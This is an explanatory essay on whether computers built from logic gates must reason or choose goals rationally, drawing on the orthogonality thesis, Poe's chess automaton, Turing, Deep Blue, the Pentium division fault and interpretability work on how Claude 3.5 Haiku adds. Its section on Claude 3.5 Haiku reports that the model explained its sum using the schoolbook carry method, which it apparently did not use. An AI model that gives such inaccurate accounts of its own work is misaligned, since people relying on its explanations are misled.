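# Must a machine built from logic gates behave rationally? Computer hardware, intelligence and the orthogonality thesis

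## Logic gates, logical reasoning and rational behaviour

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. People often suppose instead that artificial intelligence must think logically because it runs on digital computers, which consist of logic gates, and that a logical thinker must in the end settle on reasonable goals. If they were right, nobody would need to worry much about what goals a very capable AI might have. Logic gates are small circuits that take in bits (signals that stand for 0 or 1) and put out a bit according to a fixed rule such as AND or OR.

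The inference has two steps, and either could fail without the other. The first goes from the gates to the reasoning, on the grounds that if the parts obey the rules of logic, the thinking does too. In *Must Machines Be Logical?*, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, attributed this step to the habit of expecting a neatly designed machine to behave neatly. The second step goes from the reasoning to the goals. Mathematics gives a firm answer about what the hardware guarantees. Philosophers dispute what intelligence guarantees about goals, and only experiments can show what AI training tends to produce.

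### What a gate does

A truth table fully describes a gate's behaviour, with one row for each combination of inputs. AND outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. NAND, short for "not and", outputs the opposite of AND in every row.

| First input | Second input | AND | NAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Most gates today are transistors etched in silicon. Researchers have also built them from magnetic, optical, hydraulic, pneumatic and biological parts, according to *Boolean Logic*, the first chapter of the Nand2Tetris textbook. The word "logic" comes from reading 1 as "true" and 0 as "false", which is a convention. If an engineer reads 0 as "true" and 1 as "false" instead, the AND gate's table becomes the table for OR, although the circuit is unchanged.

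NAND gates have a property called functional completeness: enough of them, suitably wired, can realise every possible table from input bits to output bits. Henry Sheffer published the proof in 1913, and the idea is short enough to give here. Take any table with one output bit and pick out the rows where the output is 1. For each such row, join the inputs with AND, first putting a NOT on every input that is 0 in that row. The resulting expression gives 1 for that row and for no other. Then join all these expressions with OR, and the result reproduces the table. (A table with no 1s in it needs a separate trick, and "x AND NOT x" will do.) So AND, OR and NOT suffice, and NAND supplies all three:

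- NOT x = x NAND x
- x AND y = (x NAND y) NAND (x NAND y)
- x OR y = (x NAND x) NAND (y NAND y)

For a table with several output bits, one builds a circuit for each bit. The textbook *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science* (2019) presents the general result that every finite function has a circuit of gates that computes it. A real computer also has memory, which a bare table lacks. At each tick of the clock, the gates take the current input and the contents of memory, and produce an output and the new contents. Each tick is therefore still one table, though a gigantic one.

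A table with n input bits has $2^n$ rows, and the output in each row can be 0 or 1 independently of the others, so there are $2^{2^n}$ possible tables. Two inputs allow 16 tables, three allow 256, five allow more than four billion, and ten allow a number with 309 digits. Gates can realise any of them, so someone who learns only that a machine consists of gates has learned nothing about which table determines its behaviour.

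The amount of hardware required limits this freedom. The recipe above can need as many as $2^n$ expressions, and some tables would take more hardware than anyone could build. Sensible behaviour doesn't necessarily require less hardware than foolish behaviour.

### An umbrella and sixteen tables

Suppose a small device has two inputs, "rain is forecast" and "I am going out", and one output, "take the umbrella". The forecast is always right, and the owner wants to stay dry and to carry nothing needlessly. The owner needs the umbrella only when going out in the rain, so the output should be 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 in the other three cases. Of the 16 possible truth tables for two inputs, only AND fits these wishes.

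The exact reverse is NAND. An owner who followed it would carry an umbrella indoors and in sunshine, and leave it behind only when going out in the rain. This absurd device takes one NAND gate, while the sensible one takes two because the second gate has to invert the output of the first. The second gate is necessary because a single NAND gate connected to these two inputs can produce only NAND, "not the first" or "not the second".

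Whether the device is absurd depends on what its owner wants, which the truth table doesn't record. An owner who wants to stay dry and doesn't mind the weight of an umbrella needs a 1 in the row for going out in the rain. The other three rows can hold either value, so eight of the 16 possible tables would work. NAND would suit an owner who loves getting soaked but likes to have an umbrella at all other times.

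### Four meanings of "logical" and "rational"

People use "logical" and "rational" to mean at least four different things. A machine may follow a truth table, draw valid inferences, be good at choosing means to its goals, or have goals that are themselves reasonable, if there is a standard for that. Philosophers call the third instrumental rationality, and the fourth is the part of substantive rationality that matters for machines. Logic gates guarantee only that a machine follows a truth table, which the absurd umbrella device does as fully as the sensible one.

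An inference is valid when the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion. A gate for "if x then y" outputs 1 when x is 0, and also when x and y are both 1. This matches the truth table of a conditional sentence, but the gate is not reasoning, because it doesn't check whether y follows from x. For a machine to draw valid inferences, someone has to arrange a great many gates, or the program that runs on them, so that the machine's conclusions follow from its premises.

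Language models, the programs behind chatbots, show that machines built from logic gates can differ widely in how well they reason. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) gave 14 models 160 syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and asked whether each conclusion followed. In one example, everything with an engine needs oil, cars need oil, and therefore cars have engines. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because things without engines might need oil too. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 99.6% of the cases correctly, while Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B managed 51.9%, about what tossing a coin would give. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since GPT-OSS-20B scored 99.5% and the larger Llama 3.3 70B only 69.8%. The best of these 2025 models made almost no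 errors, so the study isn't evidence that machines reason badly. But all 14 ran on digital chips, and the logic gates in those chips didn't prevent the poor scores or explain the good ones.

Poddar and colleagues also found that 12 of the 14 models did better when logic and plausibility agreed, a pattern known in people as belief bias. This finding is less reliable than the accuracy scores. Half of the syllogisms used made-up words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and the scoring grouped these with the unbelievable ones, so a model that rejects too many arguments will look biased. The study's totals imply that a program that always answered "incorrect" would score 78% where logic and plausibility agreed and 26% where they conflicted, a wider gap than any of the 14 models showed.

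Instrumental rationality is a separate standard, and it applies whatever the goal is. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for this person to stop buying cigarettes, and irrational to take no steps at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and who knows that pressing a certain button is necessary and sufficient for it. If he intends to press the button, his intentions are coherent. Philosophers who think that reasons come from desires have to say that he ought to press it. Those who think that reasons come from what is really of value can say that he ought not to, and still grant that he is coherent.

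Logic gates don't make behaviour instrumentally rational either, because that depends on a goal, and the circuit doesn't contain one. Obeying the NAND device is a hopeless strategy for an owner who wants to stay dry, but an ideal one for an owner who loves getting soaked.

Substantive rationality is usually understood as responding properly to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of a man who bets his life savings on a horse race. His beliefs and intentions may be entirely consistent, but most people would still say the bet isn't rational because the reasons against it are so strong. In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and Worsnip call substantive rationality "reasonableness" and defend a deep distinction between it and coherence. Other philosophers, including John Broome, instead hold that rationality consists only of coherence, though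 they agree that people can have strong reasons for or against what they do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts an example from Stephen Darwall that shows how little coherence restricts a person's goals. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires using a cleaver, but doesn't intend to use one. Jo is being irrational, but it doesn't follow that Jo has a good reason to use a cleaver. Jo could resolve the inconsistency just as well by giving up the intention to kill Jay.

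Logical reasoning alone does not lead to reasonable goals, because it works from whatever premises about goals it is given. Suppose it will rain, I am going out, and anyone who goes out in the rain without an umbrella gets wet. It follows that I will get wet without an umbrella, but not that I should take one. That conclusion needs a premise about what I want or what is worth wanting. Adding "I want to stay dry" supports taking the umbrella, while an equally valid argument from "I want to get wet" supports leaving it behind. Intelligence is more than valid inference, so it might still bring a thinker to better goals in some other way, such as by discovering moral truths. Defenders and critics of the orthogonality thesis disagree about whether it can.

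### Levels of description

Part of the appeal of the inference comes from describing a machine at one level and drawing conclusions about it at another. *Won't AIs inevitably be cold and logical*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by the AI-risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that an AI's thinking need not share the qualities people associate with computers, any more than a person's thinking shares the qualities of neurotransmitters. *Aren't AIs “just math”?*, from the same supplement, calls the mistake a fallacy of composition. A computer stores a photograph of flowers in sunlight as 1s and 0s, but it is still a picture of flowers. Human brains run partly on norepinephrine, though most people never think about it.

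Reasoning from parts to whole is sometimes valid. A wall of red bricks is red, and a machine built from logic gates inherits their repeatability. A working circuit gives the same output whenever its input and the contents of its memory are the same. (Chatbots vary their answers largely because the software feeds in random numbers as an extra input.) People may half-consciously mistake this regularity for good sense. But a machine can be regular without being sensible, like the NAND umbrella device, which leaves its owner wet every time it rains.

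*The Knowledge Level*, a paper by the AI pioneer Allen Newell, lists the levels at which a computer can be described, from physical devices up through circuits, logic, the movement of data between registers, and programs. Newell added a level above programs that describes a system by its knowledge and goals. The law of behaviour at that level, which he called the principle of rationality, is that the system selects actions that achieve its goals, given what it knows. Logic gates and rationality are several levels apart. A description at the knowledge level doesn't specify a mechanism, so it can fit a person as well as a computer, but it fits either only to the extent that their behaviour matches it. The principle also takes the system's goals as given.

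Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, use "mechanomorphism" for the expectation that a machine must think in a stereotypically mechanical way. Their main example is the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who declared in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him. In February 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue offered him a pawn in the first game of their match, and he later described the move as "wonderful and extremely human". He had thought that a computer could not see the long-term consequences of changes in a pawn structure. Deep Blue searched through enormous numbers of continuations and chose the move that came out best, without any feeling for pawn structures. People find some of the moves chosen this way inspired. Kasparov won that match and lost the next, in 1997. The story is good evidence that a mechanical process need not produce mechanical-looking play, but it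 is weaker evidence about goals, because Deep Blue's programmers had specified what counted as winning.

### Goals and training

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a final goal. For the owner in the example, taking the umbrella is an instrumental goal. Staying dry might be a final goal, or it might serve a further one, such as not catching a chill. New information can remove an instrumental goal without changing the goal it served. An owner who hears that rain is no longer forecast will leave the umbrella at home but will still want to stay dry. It is much harder to say whether any discovery could show a final goal to be mistaken.

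Programmers wrote Deep Blue's goal into it. Modern AI systems get most of their behaviour from training. A neural network is a long calculation that contains a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function to the units of the next layer. The weights start out random and the outputs are useless. Training then repeats a short cycle:

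1. The network processes an example, and a formula called the loss gives a number for how far the output is from the desired one.
2. For each weight w, the training program calculates the gradient $\partial L/\partial w$, the rate at which the loss L would change if that weight changed.
3. The program shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.

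This procedure is called gradient descent. For a language model, the examples are passages of text, and the desired output is the next word or piece of a word. Training does not change the chip's gates, because the weights are stored as bits in memory.

In some networks, training chooses the gates themselves, so we can follow the umbrella device through its own training. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022) describes the method. Gradient descent can't choose directly among 16 gates because it needs quantities that change smoothly. Each unit therefore holds 16 adjustable numbers $w_1, \dots, w_{16}$, one for each two-input table, and the formula $p_i = e^{w_i} / \sum_j e^{w_j}$ converts them into probabilities. During training the unit's output is the weighted average $\sum_i p_i f_i(a,b)$, where $f_i$ is a version of the i-th gate that accepts values between 0 and 1. For instance,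 AND becomes the product $a \cdot b$, which is the probability that two independent events with probabilities $a$ and $b$ both occur. After training, each unit keeps only its most probable gate. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) still describes this as the standard way to train such networks.

If a single unit of this kind starts with all 16 numbers equal, its output is 0.5 in every case, because eight of the 16 gates output 1 in any row of the table. The unit is then trained on the four umbrella cases, using the answers that suit the owner who wants to stay dry and squared error as the loss. The first step changes each gate's number in proportion to the count of rows where that gate agrees with the answers minus the count where it disagrees. AND agrees in all four rows and rises the most, while NAND disagrees in all four and falls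 the most. Further steps widen the lead until AND is the gate that remains. Running the same procedure on the same chip with the answers reversed leaves NAND instead.

Anybody can work out what a single unit does in four cases. A large language model has billions of weights, and Yudkowsky and Soares write of "growing" such systems because the people who train them don't fully understand how they work inside. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The developers choose the examples or the scoring rule, but they have to test the model to find out what it does in situations that neither covered.

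## Poe's chess-playing machine and the belief that machines cannot err

The belief that machines cannot reason badly is much older than the logic gate. In 1769 Baron Wolfgang von Kempelen built the Turk, a figure that sat at a large box and played chess, apparently by clockwork. A later owner, Johann Maelzel, toured the United States with it, and Edgar Allan Poe saw it in Richmond, Virginia, in 1835, according to Library of America (2018). In *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836), Poe set out to prove that the machine was a hoax with a person inside. He was right, but one of his reasons was that a real machine would never lose.

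### Poe's argument

Poe first argued that no machine could play chess. He granted that Charles Babbage's calculating engine could compute and print tables without human help, but said that each step in arithmetic follows necessarily from the one before, while no move in chess determines the next. Different spectators would advise different moves, and the opponent's choices would upset any fixed sequence. Poe concluded that a mind must be choosing the Turk's moves.

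The rules of chess leave the choice of move open, but a machine can have its own rule for choosing, which takes the opponent's last move as another input. For example, "write out the legal moves and play the first in alphabetical order" is a complete rule for playing chess, although a machine that followed it would play terribly.

Poe's essay, published in the Southern Literary Messenger in April 1836, then lists numbered observations. The third is that the Turk sometimes lost, while a "pure machine", one that worked without a person, would always win. Poe reasoned that once someone has found a principle by which a machine can play chess, extending it will let the machine win a game, and extending it further will let it win every game. He thought that winning every game was in principle no harder than winning one. If the Turk was a machine, he argued, its inventor must have chosen to leave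 it unfinished. Poe found that improbable, especially because losing would give sceptics the same argument he was making.

No machine could win every game of chess, because if two such machines played each other, they could not both win. But a machine could play perfectly. Chess is finite, so one could in theory find the best result each side can force by working backwards from every possible final position. If that result is a draw, as most experts expect, even a perfect machine could only draw against a perfect opponent.

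Poe also underestimated how hard it is to extend a principle. The Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo began building a genuine chess machine in 1912 and exhibited it in Paris in 1914, according to a chronology quoted in Winter's *Chess and Computers*. It could checkmate a lone king with a king and a rook. Another 83 years passed before a computer beat a world champion in a match, and that computer still lost a game in that match. Chess programs now have an Elo rating of about 3600, according to Friedel's *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (2026). No human player has ever reached 2900, but the programs still lose games to one another.

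Poe had better evidence from watching the Turk. This evidence did not depend on the claim that a real machine would always win. The cloth over the Turk's left shoulder stirred about two seconds before the arm moved. If the opponent took back a move in that interval, the arm stayed still, even though Maelzel had his back turned and had not yet copied the change onto the Turk's own board. Someone inside was evidently watching the opponent's board. Poe also noticed that the figure rolled its eyes and shook its head only when its next move was obvious, perhaps because the hidden player was too busy at other times. The *Baltimore Gazette* had already reported that two youths saw the chess player William Schlumberger climbing out of the machine, according to MDWiki's *Maelzel's Chess Player*.

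### Turing's two kinds of error

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, answered the general claim that machines cannot make mistakes in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper proposes a test in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine to try to tell which is which. Some critics thought the interrogator could identify the machine by its flawless arithmetic. Turing replied that programmers could make the machine give wrong answers on purpose. He also argued that the criticism confuses two kinds of mistake.

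An error of functioning happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An error of conclusion happens when the machine's output, read as a statement, is false. Only the second kind depends on what the output means. Turing's examples of the second kind were a machine that repeatedly types "0 = 1" and one that generalises from observations and is bound to be wrong occasionally.

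A machine with one AND gate and one bit of memory can show the difference. The bit, m, starts at 1 and controls a lamp labelled "all swans are white". For each swan, an observer enters w = 1 if it is white and w = 0 if it isn't, and the machine replaces m with m AND w. After five hundred white swans on English rivers, the lamp is still on. The gate has followed its truth table every time, so there is no error of functioning, but the conclusion is false because Australia has black swans. Changing the label to "every swan reported so far was white" would make the conclusion true without any change to the circuit.

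If the gate breaks and always outputs 0, the lamp goes off after the first white swan. If an unlit lamp means that not all swans are white, the broken machine is right and the working one was wrong, so neither a malfunction nor a false conclusion implies the other.

Turing also explained why the claim sounds plausible. Philosophers often discuss abstract machines, which are mathematical fictions that by definition can't break down. In that sense machines never make mistakes, but they can still reach false conclusions. A chess machine that always captures the most valuable piece it can would follow its rule perfectly and still lose most of its games. Similarly, a program on a working chip can get its sums wrong. The Turk's defeats were therefore no evidence that a person was inside.

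### Minsky on neat parts and untidy behaviour

Minsky also uses Poe as his example in *Must Machines Be Logical?*, section 18.1 of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). He argues that people confuse what a machine does internally with how it will appear to behave in the outside world. In the book's terms, they mistake an agent, one of the simple parts of a mind, for an agency, which is what many such parts accomplish together. He also points out that logical language can describe illogical reasoning.

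For instance, a programmer could write a rule that commits a well-known fallacy: given "if p then q" and "q", print "p". A computer that follows this rule without error will print "it rained" when given "if it rained, the grass is wet" and "the grass is wet", even if the grass is wet only because someone left a sprinkler on.

Minsky simplifies Poe's argument when he summarizes it as saying that a real machine would be perfectly logical and so could never make mistakes. Poe did write of "unerring steps", but he was describing arithmetic, which he contrasted with chess. He argued that a chess machine would always win because an inventor could easily improve it. Minsky's diagnosis therefore fits the popular belief better than it fits Poe's essay, although Poe did assume that a machine built on a sound principle would make sound moves.

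Minsky thought logic played a modest part in thinking. People solve many problems by generating ideas and then testing them. Logic can help them test ideas but not decide which ones to generate. He compared it to grammar, which can show whether a sentence is properly formed but not which sentence to say. He added that a logical system without a goal would go on producing pointless truths such as "P or not P" for ever.

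### Kasparov and the pawn

Chess players have also made the opposite mistake of expecting too little of machines. Kasparov said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him, because intelligence includes intuition and imagination, and asked whether anyone could see a machine writing a novel or poetry. But after beating the computer Deep Thought twice that October, he predicted that machines would beat strong grandmasters within two or three years, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Chess Champ Mates Computer* (1989). Other leading players had expected more. Winter quotes a report of a 1963 Moscow television discussion in which the grandmaster Yuri Averbakh said that machines would be able to compete with masters and even grandmasters in about 35 years. Bobby Fischer wrote in 1968 that a computer could eventually become champion.

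In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov explained why Deep Blue's pawn sacrifice in 1996 astonished him. He saw no forced way for the computer to win the pawn back, though his instincts told him that the damage to Black's position would probably make up for it. Computers judged positions mainly by counting material, so he thought none would give up a pawn for a positional advantage. He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated that it would win the pawn back six moves later, so by its own calculation it had sacrificed nothing.

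A chess program of this type gives every position p a value V(p), according to three rules:

- If it is the program's turn, V(p) is the highest value among the positions it can move to.
- If it is the opponent's turn, V(p) is the lowest value among the positions the opponent can move to.
- Where the search stops, V(p) comes from a formula that adds up material and other features.

Suppose a pawn is worth 1. A quiet move keeps the position level, at 0. A sacrifice leaves the program at −1 once the opponent takes the pawn, but at +0.5 several moves later, when the program has won the pawn back and the opponent's position is worse. A program that stops searching after the capture scores the sacrifice −1 and rejects it. A program that searches far enough scores it +0.5 and plays it. Both programs follow the same rules, and neither needs a definition of a sacrifice.

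Searching that far takes more than speed. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so six moves by each side make $35^{12}$ possible sequences, or about 3.4 billion billion. At 100 million positions a second, examining them all would take over a thousand years. Programs avoid most of this work with alpha-beta pruning. Once the program finds one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it has already examined, it can skip the other replies to that move. In the best case, this cuts the number of final positions to about $2 \times 35^6$, or 3.7 billion, which would take 37 seconds. Real searches do less well, but Deep Blue also followed the most forcing lines further than the rest.

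Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built the machine, reported in their paper *Deep Blue* (2002) that the 1996 version searched 50 to 100 million positions a second and the 1997 version averaged 126 million in its longer searches. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a speed of two billion, about sixteen times the 1997 average. It also calls the formula for judging positions "dumb", although the 1997 version used over 8,000 features, including pawn structure. Deep Blue therefore relied on a good deal of built-in chess knowledge as well as on search.

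### How far "mechanomorphism" fits

Yudkowsky and Soares treat Kasparov's disbelief as a form of mechanomorphism that they call "mechanoskepticism", the feeling that no mere machine could do what a person does. They trace it to the assumption that a mind can only work the way a human mind does. Someone who assumes this will expect a chess computer to play like a person without intuition, and so miss every move that a person would need intuition to find.

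This fits Kasparov's 1989 interview well, though Yudkowsky and Soares say they are guessing at what he had in mind. It fits his surprise in 1996 less well, because he had played many computers and drawn a reasonable conclusion from how they played. Some of what he had learned still applied to Deep Blue. After losing the first game, he avoided giving it anything concrete to aim at, and he won three of the other five games and drew two. He was also right that something like intuition helps. The strongest programs now combine search with neural networks that evaluate a position without looking ahead, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that the programs play worse without these networks.

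Poe's essay is only partly an example of mechanoskepticism. His claim that chess requires a mind fits the term, but his claim that a chess machine would always win expects too much of machines. Both claims come from the same picture of machines as exact and unerring, so mechanomorphism can lead people to underrate a machine or to overrate it.

Kasparov did both in the second game of the 1997 rematch. Deep Blue passed up a chance to win two pawns and played a quiet move that left him without counterplay. He thought this so unlike a machine that he was sure IBM had cheated, according to TIME's *Did Deep Blue Beat Kasparov Because of a System Glitch?* He suspected human help because the play was too good, whereas Poe had suspected a hidden player because the automaton sometimes lost. TIME suggests that the move was a random choice caused by a bug, though other accounts place that bug at the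 end of the first game. Such a bug fits neither of Turing's definitions neatly, since the circuits execute the program correctly but the program is not what its programmers intended.

Later in the same game, Deep Blue made a real mistake that might have let Kasparov escape by sacrificing a piece. Kasparov wrote in *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch* that he resigned because he trusted the machine's calculations and assumed it would not have missed such a continuation. By the next morning, his friends had shown him a way to draw. Deep Blue won the match 3½ to 2½, so a draw in that game would have tied the match if the other results had stayed the same.

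## The Pentium division fault and how a language model adds

Kasparov lost a game by trusting Deep Blue's calculations, but trusting a computer's arithmetic is usually sensible, because arithmetic is what logic gates do best. Adding two bits takes two gates. An AND gate gives the carry, and an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, gives the digit to write down. With a few more gates per digit, engineers can build a circuit that adds numbers of any length. If reliable gates ever make the reasoning built on them reliable, they should do so in arithmetic. That makes arithmetic the hardest case for anyone who doubts that gates make a machine logical.

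### Five wrong entries in a table

Intel released the Pentium processor in 1993. In October 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor at Lynchburg College, noticed errors in his research on prime numbers. Three Pentium computers gave a wrong value for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441, while his older machines gave the right one. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reconstructs the cause from the chip's transistors, viewed under a microscope.

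The Pentium did long division in base 4 and allowed negative digits, so a later digit could make up for one that was slightly too large, much as 29 is three tens minus one. Each digit therefore only had to be close, whereas a person dividing by hand has to find exactly the right digit at each step. This let the chip look up each digit in a table. Seven bits of the current remainder and four bits of the divisor selected one of $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ entries, and the digit was −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Intel built the table from AND terms joined by OR, the same construction that proves gates can implement any truth table. One AND term can cover many entries, so 112 rows of circuitry were enough.

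Five entries in the Pentium's division lookup table held 0 when they should have held 2. Tim Coe, an engineer who had designed similar circuits, inferred from the wrong answers how the chip divided. The best-known example of the fault, 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, came from his analysis.

The chip first scales both numbers by powers of two, to about 1.000365 and 1.4999995, and doubles the quotient at the end to compensate. Each step then looks up a digit q for the current remainder p and the divisor d, and computes the next remainder:

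$$p_{\text{new}} = 4\,(p - q\,d)$$

The first eight digits are right, and they leave a remainder of about 3.943. This is 2.63 times the divisor, so the ninth digit has to be 2, the largest available. But the chip reads one of the five bad table entries and gets 0, so it subtracts nothing and multiplies the remainder by 4, giving 15.77. The circuit can only hold remainders between −8 and 8, so the number wraps round, as a car's odometer does, and becomes −0.23. The remaining steps work correctly, but they start from this wrong remainder.

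| | Correct table | Pentium's table |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth digit | 2 | 0 |
| Next remainder | 3.77 | 15.77, stored as −0.23 |
| Final quotient | 1.33382045 | 1.33373907 |
| Quotient × 3,145,727 | 4,195,835 | 4,195,579 |

Intel blamed a script that omitted five entries when copying the table to the chip. *Intel's $475 million error* rejects this explanation because 16 entries are missing, in a pattern that fits a mathematical mistake about where the region of 2s should end. Only five of them cause errors, because no division reaches the other 11. The Pentium had a circuit for testing the table, but faulty chips passed because it compared the table with the values Intel intended, which were themselves wrong. Every gate did what its wiring required, so the chip reached a false conclusion without what Turing called an error of functioning.

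To correct the fault, Intel filled all the unused entries with 2. This removed the jagged edge of the region, and the table then needed only 74 rows. The correct table took less circuitry than the faulty one, unlike the umbrella example, where the absurd device was cheaper to build.

Intel's tests had found the fault in May 1994, and the company thought it trivial. About one random division in nine billion goes wrong, and Intel estimated that a typical user would meet an error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold a competing processor, estimated one every few days and stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December. A week later Intel agreed to replace every customer's chip, at a cost of $475 million. Intel's estimate was probably closer, since Nicely appears to be the only person who noticed the fault in actual use. The case is therefore poor evidence that computers are bad at arithmetic,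 but it does show that their accuracy depends on people choosing the right circuit, because gates will carry out a wrong table as reliably as a correct one.

### Adding in a different order

Even a chip with no fault can break the school arithmetic rule that regrouping numbers does not change their sum. Most programming languages give 0.6000000000000001 for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 but 0.6 for 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3).

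Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The places after the point stand for halves, quarters, eighths and so on. One tenth would need infinitely many of these places, just as one third does in decimal, so the computer stores the nearest number it can. The common 64-bit format keeps 53 significant binary digits, and the computer rounds the result of every addition to fit.

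The stored versions of 0.2 and 0.3 are off by equal and opposite amounts, so their sum is exactly 0.5. Adding 0.1 and rounding then gives the stored version of 0.6. If 0.1 and 0.2 are added first, their sum falls exactly halfway between two numbers that the format can hold. Ties round to the number whose last binary digit is 0, which here is the larger. Adding 0.3 produces another tie, which also rounds up, so the result is one step above the stored version of 0.6.

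The Pentium's wrong quotients violated the standard for floating-point arithmetic, but these two sums comply with it, and any chip that follows the standard will reproduce them. Engineers accept the discrepancy because a finite number of bits can't represent every fraction exactly. But a program that tests whether the two sums are equal will report that they are not, and anyone who takes this to be true of ordinary numbers will be wrong.

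### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A language model runs on circuits that add and multiply. These circuits carry out the network's calculations with its weights, but they don't directly compute the sums in its text. If the text contains "36+59=", the network has to produce "95" the same way it produces any other next word.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds two numbers. Single units in a network are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore used a replacement model, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) describes in detail. The replacement model imitates the original but swaps many of its units for 30 million "features", which more often respond to one recognisable thing. To find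 out what the arithmetic features respond to, the team gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One feature, for instance, is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

For 36 + 59 they found two routes running in parallel:

1. On the approximate route, features that register the rough size of the numbers activate one for "something near 36 plus something near 60". This in turn activates a feature for "the sum is near 92".
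2. On the last-digit route, features that register the exact final digits activate the one for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", and this activates "the sum ends in 5".
3. The two results together favour 95, which is the number ending in 5 that lies closest to 92.

The last-digit route works like the memorised table of single-digit sums that many people use. But no step in this account carries a 1, so the approximate route has to determine the tens digit, and an estimate of 89 would have led to 85. The network reached its answer by combining a rough estimate with a final digit, while the chip's gates followed their truth tables throughout.

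The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9 tens. This is the method taught in schools, and it correctly shows that the answer is 95, but the model apparently did not use it. When the team traced the model's answer in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, while gradient descent separately produced a way of getting sums right.

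Some of the evidence comes from changing the original model's activity. In a list of scientific references, the "6 plus 9" feature was active where the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The last-digit route therefore affects what the model writes, even in text that doesn't look like a sum.

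The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. The replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly and copies, without explaining, the parts of the network that move information from one word to another. People also chose the features' labels, so a phrase like "near 92" is an interpretation. The language model may well have used other routes that the method missed, possibly including something closer to carrying. The study also covers only one model answering immediately, in a single word. A model that writes out a long calculation can use the digits it has written in later steps, so in that case the schoolbook method may help produce the answer.

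### Proofs that a computer has checked

Language models can do more than estimate and imitate, despite the way they add. In 2022 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed to fail at simple arithmetic such as multiplying large numbers. He hoped that an AI system would eventually fill in the details of his informal proofs, but thought this was a long way off. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he recalls the passage and admits that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years.

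On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s. It concerns two similar formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables give many more terms, but half of the determinant's terms still have minus signs and none of the permanent's do. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the minus signs allow shortcuts, so the number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant of an n-by-n table grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n.

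The proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut. As Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports, Anthropic's version establishes that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

$$2^{\,c\,(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

for some positive constant c. A fixed power $n^k$ equals $2^{k \log n}$ (with logarithms to base 2), and $(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of $\log n$, so no polynomial can keep up. OpenAI's version has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is weaker but still enough.

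*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the argument into about 73,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Three days earlier, the mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced that Anthropic's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. That proof is 17.4 million lines long in Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026).

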